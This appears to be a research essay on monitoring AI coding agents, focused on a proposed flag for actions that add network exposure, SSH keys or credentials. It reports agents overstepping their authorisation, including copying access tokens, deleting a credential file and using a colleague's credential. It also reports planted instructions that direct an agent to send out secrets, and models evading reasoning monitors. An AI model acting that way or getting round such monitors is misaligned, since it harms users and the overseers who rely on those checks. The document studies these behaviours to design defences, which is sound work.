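Sandboxes for AI agents mostly use fixed policies for network traffic. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents in locked-down environments, sends all outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows 205 named domains. Huang and colleagues describe filters that check the address, port and protocol of each connection. *Avalon-M1* uses an ordered list of rules about hosts, paths and types of web request, then ready-made permissions for common package registries, and its proxy refuses everything else.

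The *Avalon-M1* proxy also has an audit mode, which logs the requests it would refuse but lets them through. This is almost exactly the kind of flag described in the proposal. An operator could run a strict policy in this mode for a week to learn how often the policy is triggered before asking anyone to review the results.

A permitted destination may offer far more than the agent needs. The *Avalon-M1* team found that package registries could supply the solutions to some tasks, and concluded that *Avalon-M1*'s policies had to fit the task as well as the host.

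First-seen rules are a simple kind of anomaly detection. Elastic's rule on configuration files is a "new terms" rule, which fires when a value appears for the first time in some period, so nobody has to list the bad values in advance. But such rules need a stable history, and Elastic notes that short-lived sandboxes greatly increase the number of distinct processes and files. Because nearly everything is new in a container that started two minutes ago, the operator would do better to keep a history for each project or account than for each container.

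The opposite problem arises on a machine that an agent uses for months. If the agent opens a port every day, open ports become normal there, even though each new one is as useful to an attacker as the first.

A fixed rule is probably the better trigger for this flag, because whether a port is open to the internet doesn't depend on how often ports have been opened before. History is more useful for ranking the flags afterwards, since a machine's first public port deserves attention sooner than its fiftieth.

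### Elastic's rules for AI tools

Elastic's rules for processes started by AI tools combine most of these ideas. In 2026, the company matched them to a July intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion during a security evaluation.

Several of the rules depend on process lineage, the record of which program started which. In the dashboard session, Claude Code would start a shell to run the cloud provider's command-line tool and change the firewall. The command-line tool's immediate parent is the shell, which developers also use directly, so a detector has to look further back to find the agent. Elastic's rule for alerts from AI tools and their descendants collects the identifiers of AI tools running on the machine and checks whether any of them appears among the ancestors of the process behind an alert. The rule leaves out four alert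 types, including "Persistence via GenAI Tool", presumably because those already identify an AI tool.

Lineage shows what started a process but little about whether the process is harmful. Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* warns that ordinary development may trigger the rule, because AI coding tools compile the code they write to test it.

Two other rules, both from Elastic, deal with outgoing connections. *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* exempts a long list of familiar destinations, including GitHub, Hugging Face, OpenAI and the main package registries. *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* fires only for domain endings that malware often uses. Elastic expects few alerts from this second rule and considers them a strong sign of trouble. The first rule's exemptions are a weakness because anyone can put content on some of those sites,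 and the agent in the July intrusion communicated through ordinary public services.

Elastic also correlates weak signals. A new port, an unfamiliar destination and a read of a password file may each be innocent, but all three on one machine within a few minutes are harder to explain. One rule uses a language model to assess whether a machine's alerts form a single attack. According to Elastic, Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through similar triage by a language model.

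Even so, Elastic doesn't want customers to rely on sequences of events, because an attacker can avoid them more easily than a single telling outcome. It recommends keeping alerts on for four outcomes even when they come from an approved agent:

- A data-processing program or web service starts a shell, a downloader or a decoder.
- A process collects credentials.
- Someone uses those credentials, for example to read further secrets.
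- A recently created program, or one connected with an AI tool, contacts an unusual destination.

Noisier events, such as repeated package installations, can be tuned down according to the machine's role and the process lineage.

This advice lends some support to the strong version of the proposal, because it keeps the alert on however much the operator trusts the agent. But the four outcomes describe an attacker's actions, and none of them is an agent opening a port or creating a key. The clearest overlap with the three kinds of exposure is Elastic's separate recommendation to watch for persistence under AI tools. An operator who installed only these rules would detect break-ins well but would detect new exposures inconsistently.

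The evidence that the rules work is also thin. Elastic replayed the attack using public reports and mock data, rather than running the rules on the original intrusion. The replay was meant to demonstrate how Elastic's product would group the alerts, and Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage. Because Elastic sells the product, it had a strong incentive to choose a favourable demonstration, and the replay gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

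### The default block rules in auto mode

Claude Code's rules are descriptions in ordinary English, which a model applies to each action. Anthropic sorts them into four groups:

- Destroying data or sending it outside.
- Weakening a system's security, which includes installing persistence, disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions.
- Crossing trust boundaries, for example by running code from an unknown source.
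- Bypassing review or affecting other people's work.

None of the four groups of rules is devoted to attack surface, so the relevant rules are spread among them. The table below lists those that explicitly cover new exposure or come close to doing so, drawn from Anthropic's engineering article and its current documentation.

| Kind | Actions that auto mode blocks by default |
|---|---|
| Network exposure | Opening a tunnel or reverse shell that makes a local service public; forwarding ports into a sensitive remote machine; changing DNS records or TLS certificates; widening what a deployment publishes |
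| Persistence | Installing SSH keys or scheduled jobs; creating Kubernetes resources that run on every machine in a cluster; starting another agent that runs with neither approval nor a sandbox |
| Credentials | Granting cloud or repository permissions; writing to a secret manager; printing a live credential into a file or transcript; requesting the machine's own cloud credentials |

Some of these actions fall outside the definition of a surface-expanding action. For instance, requesting the machine's own credentials may only give the agent a copy of credentials that already exist.

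The documented list has no specific rule for the most basic case, opening a firewall port to the internet. The dashboard agent's first step would have to fall under a broader rule, such as the one against modifying shared infrastructure, but a test machine might not count as shared. The SSH key fits the rules much better.

How well the rules work also depends on what the operator tells Claude Code about its environment. According to Anthropic, the check by default treats any machine with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. This is a reasonable guess, but it misses a production database whose name contains neither word. The operator can replace the guess with a list of the sensitive machines.

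The list keeps changing. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces part of the version from March, when auto mode appeared. That version blocked pushing code directly to a repository's main branch, which the current version generally allows. Later versions added the rule about the machine's own credentials. A fixed policy needs this sort of upkeep, and anyone who compares flag rates over time should record which version was running.

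Willison was sceptical of the arrangement because a model applies the rules and may give different answers to the same question. He preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically. His argument is strong when the task can be done inside a sandbox, but the dashboard task couldn't be, because the developer wanted the agent to change something outside it.

Claude Code now supplements the model's review with a fixed mechanism for commands that run in its sandbox. The agent names the hosts a command needs, the model reviews them, and Anthropic's software opens access to those hosts for that command only. The access ends with the command, and few other permissions in this section have such a definite end.

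### Testing whether a machine is reachable

A detector can read every rule and label correctly and still be wrong about a machine's network access. Amazon's Sandman team tested six containers labelled as having no outgoing network access, and all six reached the internet. The label worked only when a modified version of the software installed the matching network block, and these containers had come from a different version. The software now applies the label only if it also installs the block.

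Incoming access had a similar gap. In earlier deployments, some containers had outgoing traffic blocked, but the service that ran commands inside them required no login. The team found in a test that an unrelated container on the same cluster could run commands in them. Yan and colleagues then added a token for each sandbox and network rules that the container can't change. Installing both network guards raised the median time to create a single container from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

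Six containers are a small sample, but all six failed for the same reason, so any container created the same way would presumably have failed too. A detector that compared labels before and after an action would have found no change and reported no exposure.

Sandman now runs a probe inside each grading container to compare the container's actual network access, memory limits and other settings with what the operator declared. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower probe. Each sandbox starts by trying to connect to three addresses where cloud machines can fetch their own credentials, and the run fails immediately if any of them responds.

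This probe would probably have caught the mistake at Amazon, where the missing block would also have protected the credential service. But getting no response from three addresses doesn't prove that a machine can't reach anything else.

A detector should check that a port is closed, whatever the agent reports. Liu and colleagues encountered a similar problem in *Arctic-SWE* with a clean-up step that removed old history from code repositories. They had designed the step so that a failure wouldn't stop the run. On one run the step was missing, and nobody noticed until they checked the repository's actual state after 240 training steps. They therefore check the end state and ignore whether the clean-up command reported success.

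*Permission Denied* has the most thorough checks. Before an agent starts, one set of probes confirms that each restriction blocks what it should, and a second set tries to get round the restrictions. A third set confirms that permitted actions still work, because otherwise a broken network connection would look like a working restriction. If a required probe fails, *Permission Denied* discards the attempt and starts again in a new sandbox.

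All these probes test connections going out of the sandbox, so they can't show whether outsiders can reach the dashboard. To test that, the detector needs a machine on the public internet that tries to connect after the agent changes the firewall. A second attempt from the company network would show whether the port is open to staff only. If the connection from the internet succeeds, the dashboard is exposed. If it fails, the program may have been down, so the detector should keep the event and test again later.

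The operator learns from this kind of probe that strangers can get in, but not whether anyone has. Sandman doesn't log requests on its incoming connections, so its records can't show who has used them.

### Access that already exists

An agent can also do harm with access it already has, as several cases from Anthropic's incident log showed. By default, Claude Code lets an agent read a project's secrets file and use each secret with the service it belongs to. Agents often need this access, but a detector of new exposure would not flag an agent that misused it.

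The detector will also miss a port that was already open when it took its first baseline, because it treats everything in that baseline as normal. An operator should therefore review the baseline once as if every entry were new.

A detector also can't compare systems it can't inspect. Agents create tokens and share documents on outside services, some of which keep poor logs or charge extra for logs. In those cases the detector can see only the agent's tool calls, so it can't confirm that a change took effect.

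Some of this access can be removed before the agent starts. For example, Sandman's containers have no token for the Kubernetes cluster they run on.

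## Whether the flag should ignore the agent's intent

The argument for ignoring intent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New exposure is a hazard whoever created it, because a third party can use it.
2. A monitor can't read an agent's intent reliably, and the agent's own explanation may mislead it.
3. Overeagerness, an honest mistake, a planted instruction and misalignment can all lead to the same action.
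4. The monitor should therefore flag the action itself, without asking why the agent took it.

Anthropic reasoned in much the same way when it designed auto mode in March 2026, concluding that the defence against a dangerous action is to block it, whichever of the four causes is behind it. The premises are each roughly right, but they leave out the most ordinary reason an agent opens a port, which is that the user asked it to.

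### Exposure that strangers can use

Much of the evidence that exposure is dangerous in itself comes from honeypots, decoy machines that researchers put online to see who attacks them. APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026) describes one at the University of Dhaka with two remote login ports open to the internet. The first attack came in less than an hour. Over 12 days the machine recorded 63,247 attacks from 4,262 addresses.

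*22 Seconds to Compromise* (Jiminez, 2026) describes a honeypot on a home internet connection. An automated intruder logged in with a weak password and took 22 seconds to add an SSH key, change the administrator's password and try to clear the machine's list of blocked addresses. The same source was trying logins across the whole internet, not targeting this machine in particular. The dashboard agent also added an SSH key, so a detector that compares lists of accepted keys would emit the same kind of event for both.

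An AI agent can itself be the exposed service. MITRE (2026) reports that a security researcher found hundreds of control interfaces for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for the applications connected to the agents and gain full control of the container an agent ran in. This access did not depend on who had exposed the interfaces or why.

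Honeypots exaggerate the danger, though, because researchers build them to look vulnerable. For *Decoy Databases* (2025), Song, Smaragdakis and Griffioen ran 278 decoy databases for 20 days in 2024. Of the 3,665 addresses that contacted the more realistic decoys, 324 (about 9%) exploited them, for instance by copying and deleting the data for ransom. The rest checked that the database was there, tried to log in or looked around. Jiminez notes that requiring keys instead of passwords completely defeats this kind of login attack.

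Intent also affects how large the hazard is. Let $p_o$ be the probability that an outsider misuses an opening before someone closes it, and $p_a$ the probability that the agent, or someone who has hijacked it, does so. If the two are independent,

$$P(\text{misuse}) = 1 - (1 - p_o)(1 - p_a)$$

Suppose an outsider has a 50% chance of getting through a port with a weak password, and an attacker who hijacks the agent has a 90% chance of using whatever the agent opens. The port then has a 50% chance of being misused if the agent is harmless and a 95% chance if it is hijacked. An outsider would have to steal the private half of the SSH key before using it, so their chance of getting in, $p_o$, might be 1%. The key then has a 1% chance of being misused if the agent is harmless and about a 90% chance if it is hijacked.

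These values are invented, but they show where the premise is weak. The badly protected port is worth reviewing whatever the agent intended, but the case for flagging the key depends mostly on how hard it is to rule out a bad motive.

### What the agent's explanation does to a monitor

An agent can always give a reason for its actions. Anthropic worried that an agent might write something like "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and that the model checking its actions would accept this. Even an agent that is honestly trying to help may write this if it is overeager.

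This is why auto mode hides the agent's prose from its checking model. Anthropic also withholds tool output, because planted instructions get in through web pages and files. In its example, an agent reads a file with a planted instruction to send the project's secrets to some address for "validation", and tries to do so. The checking model does not receive the file, but it can still block the action because the user never asked for the secrets to be sent anywhere.

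Anthropic tried two alternatives:

| What the checking model sees | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| User messages and tool calls | The version it adopted |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and tool outputs | Worse performance on the overeagerness test set |
| Tool calls alone | Fewest dangerous actions missed, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for |

This gives only moderate support to the premise that explanations mislead. The test set had 52 actions, and Anthropic gives no figures for the two alternatives. It also added the agent's messages and the tool outputs at the same time, so the drop may have had little to do with persuasion. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the drop. A shorter record is easier to read, and it leaves less room for the agent's framing.

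Withholding tool outputs has a drawback too. If an agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never named, the checking model can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Similarly, if the dashboard agent had sensibly opened the port to a single address, a monitor given only the command couldn't have confirmed that the address was the colleague's.

Facts from a source the agent doesn't control can fill part of this gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checking model more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on those attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. So extra information doesn't always make a monitor worse, and the source of that information probably matters a good deal.

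OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the model that reviews risky actions receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, acknowledge that testers sometimes misled this reviewer into approving commands the user hadn't approved. They don't say whether the agent's prose caused these mistakes.

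A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs doesn't settle which design is better. Planted instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and 19.03% without it, so a reviewer that reads tool outputs still helped a lot. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check at all, so auto mode had very little to stop.

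### Four causes of one command

The SSH key in the dashboard example could have come from any of the four causes:

| Cause | How the agent comes to add the key | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | It wants a way to restart the dashboard after a crash | Anyone who steals the private half |
| Honest mistake | It takes a shared server for a disposable test machine | The same people, with more to gain |
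| Planted instruction | A web page supplies the key as a "setup step" | Whoever wrote the page |
| Misalignment | It is keeping a way back for a purpose of its own | The agent |

There are real examples of new exposure from at least two of these causes, though misalignment is harder to document. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported, in which GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job. The user had only asked it to keep the job alive. For planted instructions, MITRE describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer, in which a malicious web page caused OpenClaw to store lasting instructions that let an attacker keep sending it commands.

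An investigator can often tell the causes apart afterwards. If the key appeared seconds after the agent opened an unfamiliar web page, the investigator would first suspect a planted instruction. The evidence is in the tool outputs that auto mode withholds from its checking model. It makes sense to withhold those outputs from whatever raises the flag but give them to the investigator.

The table has no row for an agent that adds the key because the user told it to, which is presumably the usual case in infrastructure work. The premises therefore don't establish that every new key should be flagged. That conclusion also requires showing that reviewing authorised changes takes little effort, or that monitors are bad at recognising authorisation.

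### Intent and authorisation

Intent is what the agent was trying to achieve, and authorisation is what the user or operator permitted. An agent can exceed its permission while trying to help, or stay within it after being hijacked. Anthropic's "user intent rules" for its checking model concern what the user wanted, so despite their name they are rules about authorisation.

A rule can ignore intent completely and still depend on authorisation. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define an overeager action this way:

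$$\text{Overeager}(op) \equiv op \notin A \ \wedge\ \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \varnothing \ \vee\ \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \varnothing\right)$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. The rest of the formula requires that the action $op$ either changed something on the system or read from a listed sensitive location. The formula does not include the agent's motive, and the definition expressly excludes intent that the agent never acts on.

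The same form works for new exposure, using the count of additions to the attack surface from earlier:

$$\text{Flag}(op) \equiv op \notin A \ \wedge\ \text{Additions}(op) > 0$$

The strictest form of the proposal drops the condition $op \notin A$ and flags every addition. The rules compare as follows when an agent opens a port:

| Agent's aim | User's permission | Flag every opening | Flag unauthorised openings | Flag bad intent |
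|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Given | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| Helpful | Not given | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Hostile | Given | Flag | No flag | Flag, if the monitor detects the aim |
| Hostile | Not given | Flag | Flag | Flag, if the monitor detects the aim |

A rule based on intent does worst on overeager agents, and Anthropic's examples are mostly of those. The strictest rule helps less than it seems to when a hostile agent does something the user permitted. If the user asked for a port to be opened to certain people and the agent did exactly that, a reviewer who sees the flag will find the request and clear the flag. The reviewer would need some other sign of trouble, such as the agent's written reasoning.

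The strictest rule is more useful when the monitor wrongly treats an action as permitted by the user, so its value depends on how often that happens.

### How monitors misjudge permission

Auto mode's checking model treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. The rule about questions addresses a real problem. Lim and Neo had an AI model continue real coding sessions while asking only "how" and "why" questions, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 treated them as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested.

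Even with this strict starting point, auto mode missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test set. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

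This is probably the best evidence for flagging exposure regardless of authorisation. The monitor was fairly good at identifying what an action would do, but worse at matching the action to what the user had said. In the dashboard session, a monitor could make the same mistake by treating "let my colleague see the dashboard" as consent to open a port to everyone. A rule that ignored the request would still flag the port.

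The evidence is limited, though. If the misses came from the 52-action test set, there were only about nine. Of the dangers Anthropic names (overwritten history, deletions and infrastructure changes), only infrastructure changes might involve new exposure. And when Anthropic hid the user's request from the checking model by showing it only tool calls, the model missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

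Authorisation is harder to judge when one agent delegates part of a task to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so everything in them looks authorised. Anthropic therefore has the checking model review the task when the first agent delegates it, while the model can still compare it with what the user asked for.

Clearer requests would help both agents and monitors. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests on four coding agents, using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user consented to. On Claude Code, removing the statement raised the rate of overeager behaviour from 0% to 17.1%. On the models that several of the agents shared, the increase was between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points. The agents were far better at respecting boundaries when the prompt stated them, and a monitor would probably also have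 trouble inferring them from a vague request.

Stating a limit doesn't always change what the agent does. When Lim and Neo added a rule against overriding read-only file protection to a project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped overriding it entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued to. The rule would still help a monitor, because it removes any doubt about whether Kimi K3 had permission.

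Developers can also measure overstepping without determining why it happened. OpenAI tests whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These rates don't measure either model's intent, but an operator may not need to know it to decide how much access to give them.

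### The burden on infrastructure work

The main practical objection is that the flag would send a lot of routine work for review, especially when an engineer uses an agent to set up servers.

The rule for flagging an action can differ from the rule for approving it. Codex already works roughly this way. When an action needs to cross the boundary of the agent's sandbox, the software sends it for review without considering the agent's motives or the user's request. The reviewer then weighs the action's risk and the user's authorization. In OpenAI's use, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones "with sufficient level of user authorization".

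Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reviewing load with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Of the seven refusals, four led the agent to a safer method and three led it to stop and ask the user. A broad trigger is evidently workable if a model does the reviewing. But crossing a sandbox boundary isn't the same as adding exposure, so an exposure flag could catch a quite different share of actions.

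An approval rate of 99% could also mean that the trigger is too broad. OpenAI advises users who see too many mundane reviews to adjust the boundary, and warns against teaching the reviewer to approve noisy requests. Similarly, an exposure flag could use a list of openings expected in advance, such as test servers that accept connections only from the same machine. This departs from the strictest form of the proposal, but the monitor still wouldn't have to infer the agent's intent.

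### What a flag shows about the agent

Another objection is that the flag is very weak evidence of whether a model is misaligned. This is correct, and a count of flags should not be treated as a measure of a model's character. Lim and Neo scored overeagerness from 1 to 10 in 900 continued sessions. Each model's average score differed by 0.47 to 0.67 between its best and worst scenarios, while models in the same scenario never differed by more than 0.43. A count of exposure flags would probably also depend more on the kind of work than on the model doing it.

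For someone trying to keep strangers out of a server, this hardly matters, because the port needs closing even if the agent meant well. The objection is more serious for AI control, which has to allow for a hostile model. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review should not count as protection against scheming. A model that hides its aims could make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never checks.

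The flag also misses sabotage that adds no exposure. Qu and colleagues gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder, and three of them deleted a file that held the only copy of the credentials for a production system. The deletion did real damage but added no exposure, and it arguably shrank the attack surface by removing a credential. Lim and Neo tested a different kind of overreach. In their test, a service rejected the agent's own credential, and a colleague's credential was in a nearby file. The three models used the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of sessions. An exposure flag would miss this too, because the credential already existed.

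An operator could extend the flag to cover deletions and borrowed credentials, but that would make it a general monitor for dangerous actions. The narrow flag covers much less, which makes it easier to define and check but means it needs other monitors alongside it. The most obvious is one that reads what the agent writes before it acts.

### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

A reasoning monitor can detect a bad aim behind an action that looks harmless. For example, opening the staff calendar adds no exposure, and agents have many good reasons to do it. But it looks suspicious if the agent has just written that it wants to find a night when nobody is on call.

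OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much this kind of access helps. It used 13 evaluations in 24 environments to test whether a monitor could predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task or relied on a hint. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Extra computing time also improved a monitor's performance more when it could read the reasoning.

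The comparison is somewhat unfair to a flag for exposure. Some of the evaluations are about why a model's behaviour changed, which its actions often give no sign of, but whether a port is open is a fact about the system. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in small models that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. The "action" there was a written answer, which often left out the explanation that the reasoning contained, whereas a firewall command has the same effect with or without an explanation.

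Some evidence also comes from real use. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's internal monitor, which reads reasoning as well as tool use, flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that people might have missed. No real session reached the top severity level, and many of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts came from deliberate testing. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out any problems that both the monitor and employees missed.

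Reasoning monitors work only as long as the reasoning is informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) collects cases in which a frontier model's visible reasoning diverged from what it then did. It proposes training models to increase

$$I(Y; C \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $C$ is the written reasoning and $Y$ is the output. The quantity measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. Training in this way improved monitors' predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks.

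However, recent frontier models have become harder to monitor. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, although most of the evidence comes from tests in which the models were told to try to evade them. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that monitorability has "no good substitute now".

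An exposure flag can't replace a reasoning monitor, since it would miss the agent reading the staff calendar. But the flag doesn't lose accuracy when a model writes down less of its reasoning, so the case for having one gets stronger as reasoning monitors get less reliable.

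## False alarms and what they cost

If a monitor flags the port that the dashboard agent opened, the flag is correct, because strangers can reach the port. But if the developer wanted the port open for an afternoon's demo, nobody needs to act on the flag. Whether it counts as a false alarm depends on what the monitor is supposed to report. Almost all of the monitor's flags are false if it is supposed to report threats, but almost none are if it is supposed to report openings.

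### Correct alerts about harmless events

Security teams struggled with false alarms long before AI agents existed. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". The interviews showed that most of the alarms people called false positives were benign triggers, meaning the alarm had correctly detected activity that turned out to be legitimate.

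One interviewee described a rule that detects outdated versions of Java. The rule works perfectly, but it produces a flood of alerts because many companies run outdated Java. The same interviewee had a customer that sells a kind of folding table called a "drop table". Every sale sets off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a database command. A more accurate rule could prevent these false alarms, but more accuracy wouldn't reduce the Java alerts, which are already correct.

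An exposure flag would mostly produce alerts like the Java ones. The categories below come from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, and the examples are invented:

| Category | Meaning | In the dashboard session |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | An attacker got in or did damage | A thief logs in with the stolen SSH key |
| Attack attempt | An attacker tried and failed | A stranger finds the port, but the token check refuses them |
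| Benign trigger | The alert is correct and the event has a legitimate reason | The developer asked for the port to be open to everyone |
| False positive | The alert mistakes harmless activity for an attack | The monitor reports a planted SSH key, but the agent only edited a comment in the key file |

The false positive rate, as defined here, is the share of harmless actions that the detector flags, so it includes benign triggers. This makes it the right measure of the burden on reviewers, who spend time on benign triggers as well as on detector errors. But it is a poor measure of the detector itself, because, as Alahmadi and colleagues point out, calling benign triggers false positives suggests that the technology is broken.

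An operator who wants fewer benign triggers mainly needs better information about what people have allowed. One analyst in the interviews described a large burst of unusual network traffic that the team had to investigate. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told them about, although the network team sat right next to them, and they had to find out who had installed it. An agent's actions are easier to check because the session log usually contains the user's request, which a reviewer can read in seconds.

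### Base rates and precision

Benign triggers outnumber real threats mainly because real threats are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what this means for a monitor. If $I$ means that a log record belongs to an intrusion and $A$ means that the monitor raises an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

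The left side is the precision. On the right, $P(I)$ is the base rate of intrusions, $P(A \mid I)$ is the share of intrusive records that the monitor catches, and $P(A \mid \neg I)$ is the false positive rate.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen computers, a million log records a day and one security officer. Two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, make 20 intrusive records in a million, so $P(I)$ is 0.00002. Suppose the monitor catches all of them and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Then

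$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{0.00002 \times 1}{0.00002 \times 1 + 0.99998 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.66$$

About two thirds of the alarms are real (the paper misprints this as 0.66%). With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which still sounds very good, precision falls to about 2%, because even a tiny share of the many harmless records far outnumbers the 20 that matter.

The detection rate makes much less difference to precision. If the monitor catches only 70% of intrusive records, precision at the lower false positive rate falls from 66% to 58%. The operator may care a great deal about the 30% it misses, so precision alone is not enough to judge a monitor.

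Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms even if 58% of them were real. That was a guess, and security teams now work with much lower precision. But Axelsson also advised designers to keep false alarms rare enough by leaving out any rule with even a remote chance of firing on harmless activity. That advice would exclude the strong version of the exposure flag, which consists entirely of such a rule.

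### What security teams have measured

Axelsson had to assume the numbers, while Yang and colleagues could count them. They studied 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, covering most of the period from April 2018 to July 2022. The centre received about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020. From December 2020, after it had tuned its rules and started blocking some suspicious addresses automatically, it received about 24,000 a day. The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from this later period by cause:

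| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Failed attack attempts | 27% |
| Unknown | 24% |
| True attacks | 0.01% |

Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of these alerts. That left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine, or roughly 1,500 each.

The 0.01% is less informative than it looks because it represents 1,114 alerts from only three attacks, and one attack produced 1,101 of them. The measured precision therefore rises when an attacker triggers many alerts, and it may leave out quiet attacks entirely. Four of the 11 successful attacks during the full period of the alert record triggered no alert that helped detect them.

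The noisy attack also supports flagging exposure. In November 2021, someone broke into a database server that was open to the internet and had a username with no password. The monitoring system raised its first alert two minutes after the break-in, when the attacker used the server to scan other machines. An analyst cut the server off about three and a half hours after the break-in. A flag raised when the owner first opened the database would have come before the attack. But on a network that is partly open by design, the flag would have looked much like a benign trigger, so a reviewer might well have dismissed it.

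The 49% does not apply directly to agents, because very few of the benign triggers involved a new port, key or token. The largest groups came from outside firms the centre had hired to test its security (2.7 million alerts), failures in the logging system (2.6 million) and other organisations' web domains hosted at the centre (1.4 million). The data also come from a single centre and leave out alerts from software on individual machines, which would be closer to what an agent monitor sees.

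Identifying benign triggers took a lot of work too. The researchers and two of the centre's analysts went through the alert types by hand but couldn't explain almost a quarter of the alerts. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

Real incidents were also very rare among the alerts at another centre. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), which examines how to write less noisy detection rules, covers about 30 million alerts from that centre over 390 days. The centre recorded 42 incidents in that time, or about one for every 700,000 alerts.

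The most relevant recent figures come from Uber's monitoring of its employees' coding agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day and sends suspicious ones to analysts. The analysts labelled 34% of these alerts as true, 17% as true but not malicious, and 49% as false. The true but not malicious alerts are close to what other teams call benign triggers, and most came from Uber's own security testers.

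The 34% precision of Uber's system is far higher than the supercomputing centre's, partly because the system filters sessions before a person sees them. Even at that precision, alerts about exposed credentials quickly exceeded what the analysts could review by hand.

Li and colleagues also tested the system on 302 invented tasks, 42 of them malicious. Three rival detectors flagged 12% to 15% of the 260 harmless tasks, which at Uber's volume would mean well over 1,000 false alarms a day. Uber's system flagged none of the harmless tasks and caught 28 of the malicious ones. In real use, about half of its alerts were false. Malicious sessions were much rarer there than in the test, and many harmless sessions involved large, complicated codebases. A test with 260 harmless tasks is also too small to rule out a false positive rate of 1%, which would produce about 100 false alarms a day.

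A much simpler rule worked very well at Uber, which added a filter that looks for passwords and keys in prompts before the agent receives them. Of the 212 credentials it detected, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. The filter doesn't need to understand intent because a live key in a prompt is nearly always a problem. A rule that flags exposure is just as easy to define, but it would be less precise because ports are very often meant to be open.

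### Alert volumes at AI companies

AI companies' own monitoring produces few alerts for people to read. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a filter for false positives leaves about 50 agent sessions a week for researchers to review by hand. OpenAI had roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of sessions. These numbers are small because automated filters discard nearly everything first, so they reflect the size of the review budget more than how often agents do something risky.

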